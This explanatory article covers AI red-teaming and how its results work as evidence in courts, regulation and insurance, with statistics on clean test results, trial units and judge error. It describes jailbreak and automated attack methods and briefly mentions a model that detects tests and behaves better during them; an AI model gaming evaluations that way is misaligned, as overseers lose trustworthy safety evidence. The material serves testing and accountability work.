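# Adversarial test results as legal evidence of AI safety

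## How AI systems are attacked in tests, and where the results meet the law

Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, means trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its failures. The name comes from the military and cybersecurity, where a "red team" plays the enemy and looks for weak points in a plan or computer network. Developers of chatbots and similar systems took up the method because users can type anything into them, and no one can list in advance every way they might go wrong. Large developers now routinely attack their own models before release and publish some of the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and known risks.

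*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies that build foundation models (the large general-purpose models underneath most chatbots) to red-team them and share the results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The paper also cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to disclose their adversarial testing.

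Engineers red-team AI systems to find things to fix, but lawyers, officials and insurers now handle the results too. A court or regulator wants to know whether the system was safe enough, or whether its maker took enough care, and a test that is useful to engineers may be poor evidence on either point.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a company has built a customer service chatbot that will answer a million messages a month. Before launch, the company wants to know whether a user could get dangerous instructions out of it, such as how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products.

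Singh and colleagues reduce most exercises to four steps: organise a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse what they find. In practice, the testers first choose a harm and write a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can reach and what the attacker wants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of questions a threat model should cover. One is whether the attacker can only type messages, or can also plant text in the tool outputs that the system reads or write to its memory. Another is whether the attacker aims to steal data or to knock the service offline. The fictional chatbot has a simple threat model, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who can only type messages.

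Testers also have to decide what to attack. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) separates tests of the model from tests of the whole system around it, and customers only use the whole system. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that components that are safe alone can be vulnerable in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by adding the right controls.

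In cybersecurity, the red team and its host agree on written rules of engagement before testing. These cover the scope, the threat model, the limits on the testers and the timetable for disclosure. Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams are weak at this, based on a review of 99 AI red-teaming papers, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage. Company teams may do better, since the review covered only published papers. A missing threat model is a nuisance for engineers but a bigger problem for a court, which then has a number without a statement of what it measures.

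Testers next need attacks, which they can write themselves, take from a public collection or generate with another language model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) asked an attack model for 20 prompts at a time until it had 100.

The replies then have to be scored. In the same experiment, a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each pair of attack and reply from 1 to 10, and the experimenters counted a rating of 6 or more as harmful. A reply rated 5 therefore counted as a pass. With a cut-off of 5, the same replies could have produced a worse result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the scorer the "judge", which may be a person, a language model or a simple program that searches for a fixed string of text. The paper stresses that the judge only approximates the criterion the testers care about. Where that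 criterion is a regulation or a company policy, the real standard would be an expert's ruling on whether the reply broke it, and testers rarely have such a ruling for every reply.

After scoring, the company tries to fix what failed. Engineers can often close a conventional security hole with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For example, researchers have studied images doctored to fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress. The usual response is to put several layers of safeguards around the model to make attacks harder. For the chatbot, that might mean a filter on outgoing replies as well as further training.

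The testers then attack again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends turning every successful attack into an automated regression test that each new version must pass before release. It also warns that a system that passes at deployment may fail after a model upgrade, so a result applies only to the version tested, with the settings and tools it had at the time.

The last step is to report the results. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes a template in which the developer names the harm and its threat model, describes how the testers attacked, and gives the exact number of attempts and failures. Developers already have this information. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and attempts. Reports also have to reach other people who can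 act on them. Sinha and colleagues mention that researchers told OpenAI about a technique for extracting training data. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had the same one.

### Fixed prompts, human campaigns and automated attack

The simplest adversarial test is a fixed set of prompts. The testers write or borrow the set, send each prompt to the system and score the replies. AdvBench, a widely cited public set, has 520 prompts. Anyone can cheaply rerun a fixed set on a new version or on a competitor's product. But the testers don't use the system's replies to adjust later prompts.

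In a human campaign, an expert tries something, reads the reply, changes the wording or the pretext and tries again, perhaps over hundreds of messages. This adaptive approach looks more like what a determined attacker would do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends human campaigns for the multi-step and context-dependent attacks that automated tools miss.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual setup for automated attacks, in which an attack model generates inputs, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. Some automated tests produce a list of prompts in advance and then work like a fixed set. Others feed the target's replies back to the attack model, which revises its next attempt, so they work like a human campaign at a much larger scale.

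The trial unit is whatever counts as one independent attempt. For a fixed set of prompts, that is normally the prompt, but Kaur argues that for an adaptive campaign it is the whole campaign. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, the probes depend on one another and make up one trial. A developer that reports this as "100 attempts, no failures" has overstated its sample a hundredfold. To run a second trial, the testers must start afresh, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

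Testers usually summarise the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harmful output they sought. If the judge marks 10 replies out of 200 as harmful, the rate is 5 per cent. The meaning of the rate depends on testing choices that the percentage does not show. One team may send each prompt once, while another may sample 50 replies to each prompt and count a success if any of them is harmful. If a system gives a harmful reply to one try in a hundred, the first method would show a rate of about 1 per cent and the second, if the tries are independent, about 40 per cent.

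Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing such figures is a mistake, like a medical study comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Even a properly counted rate describes only the attacks, settings and judge used in that test. Concluding that one system is safer than another, or safe at all, goes beyond that result and requires a reason to think the test measured the right thing.

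After its last round of fixes, the company sends the chatbot a fixed set of 520 attack prompts, once each, and the judge marks no reply as harmful, so the attack success rate is zero. The harm rate is the true probability of a harmful reply under stated conditions and a stated scoring rule. A clean result like this one rules out a high harm rate under the tested conditions, but not a low one. At a million messages a month, the chatbot will handle another 520 messages roughly every 23 minutes.

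### Four places where the result may turn up

The company's report may end up in court, where a judge or jury has to decide whether the company is liable for a particular injury. Either side may want the report in evidence, if the judge admits it. In New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, test results served the state, though developers tend to think of them as evidence for their own defence. According to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, the university's Damon McCoy was an expert witness in the case and cited Meta's internal tests, in which its chatbots violated content policies up to 67 per cent of the time. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) adds that the product was unreleased. A defendant would want the jury to hear that, since one purpose of testing is to hold back products that fail.

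A New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta, and a judge later ordered the company to pay a further $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The jury found that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. That issue is much broader than chatbot tests, so the sums don't show how much the red-team evidence mattered.

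A regulator may instead use the report to check whether the company did what the regulation requires and can document it, even if nobody has been harmed.

Evidence of adversarial testing may also support a statutory defence, if a statute protects companies that test in a certain way from liability. The court then compares the company's testing with the conditions in the statute. Such a defence could be available to many companies, because AI statutes can apply broadly. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, for example, applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state and to anyone who does business there.

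Finally, the company may attach the report to an insurance application. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. The underwriter estimates how many claims the chatbot will generate and how large they will be. The report only has to improve that estimate, not prove anything to a legal standard.

### Safe, careful and compliant

People who cite a test result in any of these settings may be making one of three claims, and they often shift from one to another. "The chatbot was safe" is about the system, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how the company behaved. "The company was careful" is about conduct, and depends on what the company knew and could reasonably have done at the time. "The company followed the rule" is about whether its conduct matched the rule's text.

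Any of these can be true while the others are false. A company that never tests anything may happen to release a safe chatbot. A careful company may run every sensible test and still miss a prompt that leads to an injury. And if a statute requires "adversarial testing" without saying how much, a company might comply by running ten weak prompts that reveal little about the chatbot.

The clean result on 520 prompts matters to a claim that the system is safe, as does how closely the prompts resemble what users will send. If the claim is that the company took care, the decision to test is itself some evidence, and a test that found failures might show more care than a clean one if the company then fixed them. If the claim is that the company complied with a rule, the score may be irrelevant, because a rule can require a company to test and keep records without setting a pass mark.

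### The legal vocabulary

Say a customer follows a dangerous reply from the chatbot, gets hurt and sues the company for negligence. According to the glossary of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the plaintiff in a civil case generally has the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove disputed facts. The customer therefore has to prove negligence, and the company doesn't have to prove that its chatbot was safe. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* divides the burden into producing enough evidence for a rational decision in one's favour and then persuading the judge or jury. Among other things, the customer must prove a breach, meaning that the company failed to use reasonable care, the conduct negligence law expects of a prudent actor in the same circumstances.

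A presumption is a fact that the law takes as true without direct proof, and it is rebuttable if the other side can defeat it with enough evidence. In US federal civil cases, the default rule, given in Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, is that the party opposing a presumption must produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion does not shift. A presumption that a company took reasonable care if it passed a recognised test might therefore change little in the customer's lawsuit, because the customer already had to produce evidence of carelessness. It would help the company more where the company has the burden, such as when it must show a regulator that its product meets the legal requirements. A statute can give a presumption more force than the default.

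A defendant who raises an affirmative defence has the burden of proving it. LSD.Law's *affirmative defense* paraphrases the defendant's position as "Yes, I did X, but here's why I shouldn't be held responsible for it." If a statute made adversarial testing an affirmative defence, the chatbot company would have to prove that it tested as the statute requires, and gaps in its records would count against it rather than the customer.

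A safe harbour is a legal provision that removes or limits liability for those who meet stated conditions. Winston & Strawn's *What Is a Safe Harbor?* cites US copyright law, which limits the liability of online services for what their users do. A closer model for AI testing may be the state laws covered in Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure*, which limit civil liability for organisations that maintain a qualifying cybersecurity programme. If a legislature writes a safe harbour as an affirmative defence, the defendant has to prove that it met the conditions.

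In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also mean protecting outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith, so that a company won't sue them or close their accounts for breaking its terms of use. This meaning is unrelated to a developer's liability to injured customers. Sinha and colleagues list reasonable legal protection for such testers among the host organisation's responsibilities, and note that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't offer it.

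## How much a clean test result proves

The chatbot's clean result on 520 prompts gives an upper bound on its harm rate. If the harm rate is p, a single prompt passes with probability 1 − p. All 520 pass with probability (1 − p)⁵²⁰, assuming that the prompts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. If p were 2 per cent, the company would get a clean result only about 3 times in 100,000, so it can more or less rule out 2 per cent. Lower rates are harder to rule out. At 0.57 per cent, or about one reply in 174, the chance of a clean result is 5 per cent. Kaur gives 0.57 per cent as the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound for zero harms in 520 prompts.

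If customers' messages are like the test prompts, a rate of 0.57 per cent would mean about 5,700 harmful replies for every million messages. A company that handles a million messages a month therefore can't use its clean result to rule out thousands of harmful replies a month.

The usual shortcut for bounding the risk of an event that hasn't occurred in n independent trials is the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound at roughly 3/n. Doctors have used it for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were claiming series of operations with no deaths or complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an older example about contrast agents, the substances that radiologists give patients before a scan. The standard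 agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 patients per 10,000, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the standard one, so the clean record doesn't show that the new agent is safer.

The bound means that if the chatbot's harm rate were 0.57 per cent or higher, a clean result would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. It is easily misread as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.57 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the same mistake in criminal trials, where it is called the prosecutor's fallacy. An expert testifies that an unrelated person would have a 5 per cent chance of matching the blood at the scene, and jurors conclude that the defendant is 95 per cent likely to be the source. If the defendant had a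 1 per cent chance of being the source before the match, the probability after it is about 17 per cent. Likewise, putting a probability on the chatbot's harm rate requires first saying how probable the different rates were before the test.

Treating the upper bound as a forecast is also a mistake. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in a screening programme that had previously returned about 13,000 correct negatives. Winkler and colleagues calculated a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder when they used the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, and a 5.3 per cent chance when they used their own best estimate. The seemingly cautious bound therefore understated her risk. For the same reason, an insurer who wants the expected number of claims from the chatbot shouldn't start from the upper bound of 5,700 harmful replies.

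### Comparing two harm rates

The upper bound separates believable harm rates from unbelievable ones, but a court or regulator may also want to know how far the test should change its mind. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio for this, which is how much more probable the result is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. Let pᵤ be the harm rate of an unsafe system and pₛ the harm rate of a safe one. The unsafe system gives a clean result on n prompts with probability (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ and the safe one with probability (1 − pₛ)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives

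[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more the result favours safety. In the worked examples, Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate because a 50 per cent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.

Suppose a system counts as unsafe if it responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts and safe if it does so for 0.5 per cent. The ratio of their chances of a clean result on 520 prompts is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.073, so the safer system is about 14 times as likely to give one. If the harm is ten times rarer, with rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the safer system is only 1.3 times as likely to give a clean result. The same clean result on the same prompts is then barely evidence of safety.

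An expert witness has some freedom in choosing which harm rates to compare. If "safe" means a harm rate of zero instead of 0.5 per cent, the factor of 14 becomes about 186 with no new data. Anyone weighing the ratio should first ask which two rates the expert compared.

Kaur uses the term "false-certification probability" for the chance that a system with a given harm rate passes the test. A chatbot with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would give about a thousand harmful replies a month, and it would pass the 520-prompt test 59.4 per cent of the time. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, it would pass only 0.5 per cent of the time. These figures assume the company runs the test once. If it could try up to three times with fresh prompts and report only the clean run, the 0.1 per cent chatbot would pass about 93 per cent of the time.

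Kaur also works out how many independent prompts, all clean, a developer needs for claims of different strength.

| What the clean result has to achieve | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% | Harm rate 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be twice as likely from a system with half the harm rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Hold false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
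| Be 10 times as likely from a system with half the harm rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Be 100 times as likely from a system with half the harm rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The chatbot's 520 prompts are enough to support the first three claims at a harm rate of 1 per cent, but none of them at 0.1 per cent. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000, and a fixed prompt set of that size can't support even the weakest claim in the table for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000. For such harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop building bigger prompt sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't say which harms are that rare, because most catastrophic harms have no estimated rate and the estimates that exist are contested. The 100,000 limit is also an assumption.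 Sending a million prompts to a chatbot is not very expensive, though writing a million attacks that aren't variants of one another would be difficult.

Showing that a new version is safer than the old one takes a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the company would need about 3,679 prompts per version. With 520 prompts per version, it would detect the improvement less than a quarter of the time.

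### When one prompt fails

If the judge had marked exactly one of the 520 replies as harmful, the likelihood ratio would be (pᵤ/pₛ) × [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹, where the first factor comes from the failure and the second from the 519 prompts that passed. With an unsafe rate of 0.1 per cent and a safe rate of 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 1.54, so one failure is slightly stronger evidence against the chatbot than a clean result would be in its favour. For rarer harms, if the unsafe rate is still twice the safe rate, the ratio for a single failure approaches 2, while a clean result becomes worthless as evidence.

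Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight as evidence at a harm rate of 0.133 per cent. Above that rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence. At about 0.27 per cent, a single failure is no evidence in either direction, and at higher rates it counts in the chatbot's favour. At 1 per cent, for example, an unsafe chatbot would fail about five of the 520 prompts and a safe one between two and three, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either.

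The analysis so far concerns how often the chatbot gives harmful replies, but a claimant may only need to show that it can give one. If the testers reproduce a failure, and their procedure would report such a failure by mistake one time in twenty, the likelihood ratio on that question is 20. A clean result is very weak evidence that the chatbot can't give a harmful reply, because one that gives the recipe once in a million messages will almost always pass. Kaur warns against comparing the two ratios, since they apply to different questions.

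### What counts as one trial

Every figure so far comes from multiplying probabilities across prompts, which is valid only if the prompts are independent. This assumption failed in *People v. Collins*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the prosecution asked a mathematician to multiply the probabilities of several features of a couple seen at a robbery, which gave odds of 1 in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because the features weren't independent (men with beards, for example, are more likely than other men to have moustaches).

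The same mistake is easy to make with adaptive campaigns. If the company counts an expert's hundred probes as a hundred clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3 per cent. The campaign should count as a single clean trial, which gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the chance that a whole campaign succeeds. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) includes a less extreme example, in which a check on an automated evaluator found no false alarms. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 13.9 per cent if each component is a trial (0 of 20) and 5.4 per cent with a finer unit (0 of 54).

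Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, add a further complication. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. The testers start the agent at the beginning of each step ten times, and it fails all 40 times. They want 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing the whole task. The 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the start of the task, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Readers of a test report therefore can't interpret the 40 failures without knowing how much progress a failed attempt erases. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the testers' prepared starting points, and the test can't verify this.

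Fixed prompt sets have a milder version of the problem. People who write them often produce many variants of one template, and a chatbot that refuses one request for a poisonous gas recipe will probably refuse the same request with a different cleaning product. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. If the 520 prompts come in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1 per cent. With families of 25, they are equivalent to about 153, and the bound is about 2 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly.

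Sending each prompt many times doesn't solve the problem. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the US standards agency's 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes a model's performance on a benchmark's questions from its performance on the larger set of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. With fifty replies to each of the 520 prompts, or 26,000 in total, the company would have a very good idea of how the chatbot handles those prompts but would learn much less about the ones it didn't write.

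Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how a report can leave the trial unit unclear. It gave results for 328 held-out prompts, and on four of them the model produced a response that the judge rated worse than a fixed refusal. Treating each prompt as one trial, Kaur gets a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate of harmful responses, which readers can't calculate from the card. Anthropic did report that the model went wrong in about half of its sampled responses to one of the four prompts.

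### Checking that the test can find the harm

A test that can't detect a harm will always give a clean result. Medicine has the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

AI testers can measure their own thoroughness by running the same attack on a positive control, a model they already know can produce the harmful output, and recording how often the attack works. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90 per cent of the time against the control and 10 per cent of the time against a model with an acceptable level of risk. If the campaign then fails against the chatbot, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. That failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for a harm with a rate of 0.1 per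 cent. A good campaign can therefore provide as much evidence as a large prompt set with much less effort, even though it counts as a single trial.

The campaign in this example is useful because it rarely works on acceptable models. If it succeeded 90 per cent of the time against the control and 85 per cent of the time against acceptable models, five failed campaigns in a row would be weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failure of the original campaign. A developer that advertises only its attack's high success rate against the control hasn't shown that the attack works much less often on acceptable models. Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the arithmetic, and they don't describe any real procedure. Real figures are hard to find because developers routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. The rate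 for acceptable models is even harder to estimate because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

A weak judge can also hide failures. If the chatbot's judge catches only half of all harmful replies, the 0.57 per cent bound covers only the replies it would catch, and the bound for all harmful replies is about twice as high. A positive control would expose such a judge, but it might not expose a model that detects tests and behaves better during them, because the control may not do the same. A clean result from such a model is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

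### How much evidence is enough

The likelihood ratio is only one input to a decision. By Bayes' theorem, the post-test odds that a system is unsafe equal the pre-test odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a regulator thinks the chatbot's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. After the clean result on 520 prompts, the regulator should put the chance of the higher rate at about 7 per cent. A regulator who began with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher rate should still put it at about 42 per cent.

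Whether 7 per cent is low enough depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it is L times as bad, the regulator should allow release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to L. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at most 1/(L × prior odds). A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a delay needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 per cent and 9,204 if it is 0.1 per cent. The company's 520 prompts give a ratio of 0.073, which is too high for this regulator but would be low enough if the regulator thought an unsafe release only ten times as bad as a delay.

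The prior odds are likely to cause the most argument. Winkler and colleagues point out that prior beliefs matter especially when a study has seen no events, because the data do little to correct them. Even the standard priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give 95 per cent limits for the new contrast agent that range from nearly zero to 1.8 per cent. Winkler and colleagues got a limit of 0.11 per cent when they used a prior based on the old agent's record. A company could similarly base a prior on the record of its earlier chatbots, and a claimant could reply that the new one is a different product.

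### Why "more likely than not" is a different test

In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof has to show that its version is more likely than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a 50 per cent threshold by the same reasoning, assuming that wrongly holding a defendant liable is as bad as wrongly letting one off. If wrongly holding a defendant liable were nine times as bad, the threshold would be 90 per cent. The regulator above needs about 99 per cent because it treats one error as 100 times as bad as the other. The same test report might therefore seem enough for a company to win in court but not to satisfy the regulator.

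A 50 per cent threshold is a strange one to apply to a clean result, though. Someone who starts from even odds is already at the threshold, and any clean result takes them past it, however small the test. If the choice is between harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the 520 clean prompts raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to about 56 per cent. A single clean prompt would also raise it above 50, by a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

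Courts also decide the facts of a particular case, not which of two harm rates is correct. In the customer's lawsuit, those facts might be whether the company took reasonable care and whether the chatbot's reply caused the injury. If the chat log contains the dangerous reply, proof that such replies are rare doesn't change the fact that the chatbot gave this one.

Scholars have also long disagreed about whether a high probability is enough for a verdict. In a well-known hypothetical, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company owns 80 per cent of the buses in town. Most people think she shouldn't win against Blue Bus on that figure alone, though it is well above 50 per cent. Some scholars call this reaction a bias and note how often eyewitnesses are wrong. Others say the figure isn't evidence about what Blue Bus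 did, because it would be the same whatever the company had done.

Test results are better evidence than the bus figure in that respect, because the score on 520 prompts depends on how this chatbot behaves, and a worse chatbot would be more likely to fail. But the score has little to do with what happened in one customer's conversation. Some scholars in this debate also think courts should discount a case that rests on less evidence than one would expect. That criticism would apply to a company that offers a single percentage but withholds the prompts, the logs and the earlier runs.

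### What a report would have to contain

In their *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* for American judges, Kaye and Stern (2025) observe that disputes over statistical evidence are often about its weight or sufficiency rather than its admissibility. They suggest asking an expert how the analysis came about, whether the expert considered other analyses, and what results those gave. An expert would struggle to answer these questions about most published red-team results.

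Kaur's reporting template is an attempt to fix this. It has 22 fields, which the developer fills in once for each model and each category of harm. The developer would state the threat model, the exact counts, the trial unit, the number of replies per prompt and the correlation between related prompts, and give the upper bound with and without an adjustment for that correlation. Other fields cover the attack's success rates against a positive control and against acceptable models, the likelihood ratio that follows from them, and the prior odds and cost ratio behind the chosen threshold. The developer also has to state the strongest claim the test supports. If it suspects the harm is too rare for any feasible test, it has to say so and point to its other evidence.

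Kaur says that developers already have all the data they need for this. They do have the counts, but probably not all of the rest. Many would have to run new tests to measure the success rate against acceptable models, for example, and Kaur admits elsewhere that this rate is hard to estimate. Developers could still publish the counts, the trial unit and the upper bound now.

The case for the template rests partly on Kaur's review of nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The disclosures rarely gave exact counts, and none gave the information about related prompts that a reader needs to interpret a harm rate. They date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review can't show how developers report tests now. Official guidance hasn't filled the gap. A best-practice document on AI evaluation from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes both red-team testing and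 the interpretation of results from its scope.

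## Why a test score may not hold in use

Suppose the company sends its chatbot 50,000 attack prompts instead of 520, and the judge still marks no reply as harmful. The upper bound on the harm rate falls from 0.57 per cent to about 0.006 per cent, but it still applies only to that kind of prompt, scored by that judge, on that version of the chatbot. Kaur sets three conditions for applying a test result to real use: the sample has to be large enough, the test inputs have to represent the real ones, and the system's good behaviour has to extend to attacks that the test left out. Sending more prompts of the same kind helps only with sample size.

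### Comparing scores from different tests

Courts and regulators will often see attack success rates compared between two products, or for one product before and after a fix. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the requests, the assumed attacker, the definition of success and how the testers combined repeated tries. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test estimated its probability accurately. A confidence interval covers only random sampling error, so it doesn't help establish either condition.

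Chouldechova and colleagues give an example involving jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. Huang and colleagues tested a new jailbreak against an older one on Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89 per cent for the new attack and 31 per cent for the older one. With the new method, they generated 392 replies to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and counted a success if that reply was harmful. With the older method, they generated one reply per prompt. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time, so the two percentages are weak evidence of which method is stronger. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20 per cent under most of the settings the new method varied. Most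 of the apparent gain came from trying many times with settings that made the replies more varied.

The prompts can also be unsuited to what the test is meant to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were meant to violate AI providers' usage policies, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80 per cent of the time in the political activities category, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts in that category and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A claimant who quoted the 80 per cent figure in good faith could therefore badly mislead a jury.

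Even with good prompts, the judge may make different mistakes on different systems. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies to half of the test prompts, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. On the first chatbot, it correctly flags 76 per cent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful replies is 46 per cent. On the second, it correctly flags 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, so the measured rate is 60 per cent, and the second chatbot looks much worse even though the two are equally safe. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a similar problem in practice, when their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

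False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If a chatbot never gives a harmful reply and the judge scoring its replies wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, a test with 520 prompts will show about five failures.

Anyone shown two attack success rates should ask whether the testers used the same prompts, number of tries and definition of success, and how often the judge that scored the outputs was wrong about each system. They should also ask for the logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

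### Test prompts and real messages

Kaur compared two public prompt sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. One measure of similarity used the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network that represents sentences as points in space. On these measures, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries.

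This is not very surprising, because the benchmarks consist of requests for harmful things, and prompts on any single theme will resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. Kaur also accepts that the comparison covers only ordinary use. Attack prompts could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still resemble real attacks, as their designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one should come before making the benchmarks bigger.

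However similarity between test prompts and real messages is measured, a clean result limits the harm rate only for messages drawn from the same source as the test prompts, unless there is reason to think the system responds to other messages in the same way. In principle, a system could pass the whole test and fail on nearly every real message, if its failures were concentrated in a kind of message that the testers almost never sent.

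For the customer service chatbot, the figure of 5,700 harmful replies per million messages assumed that customers write like the test prompts. Suppose instead that one message in a thousand is an attack and that these attacks do resemble the test prompts. The clean result on 520 prompts then allows up to about six harmful replies a month to attackers, but it doesn't measure how the chatbot handles the other 999,000 messages. Those include questions from ordinary customers, such as one who asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix and gets the wrong answer. A person who sues is at least as likely to be that customer as someone who was trying to break the chatbot.

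In that lawsuit, the judge should ask which test prompts resembled what the customer typed. An underwriter has to think about all the customers, and should ask what kinds of message the chatbot will receive, in what proportions, and which kinds the tests covered. Kaur's reporting template has a field for this, where the developer gives the distance between the test prompts and each part of the expected traffic.

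### Attackers who adapt

A developer can train its system to refuse the prompts in a fixed, public test set, but a real attacker who meets a refusal can try something else. Kaur distinguishes refusing specific wordings from avoiding the harm however someone asks for it, and only the second would protect against a determined attacker. To tell them apart, Kaur recommends reporting how consistently the system responds to rewordings of the same request and how much more often it fails against kinds of attack that the developer kept out of its usual tests.

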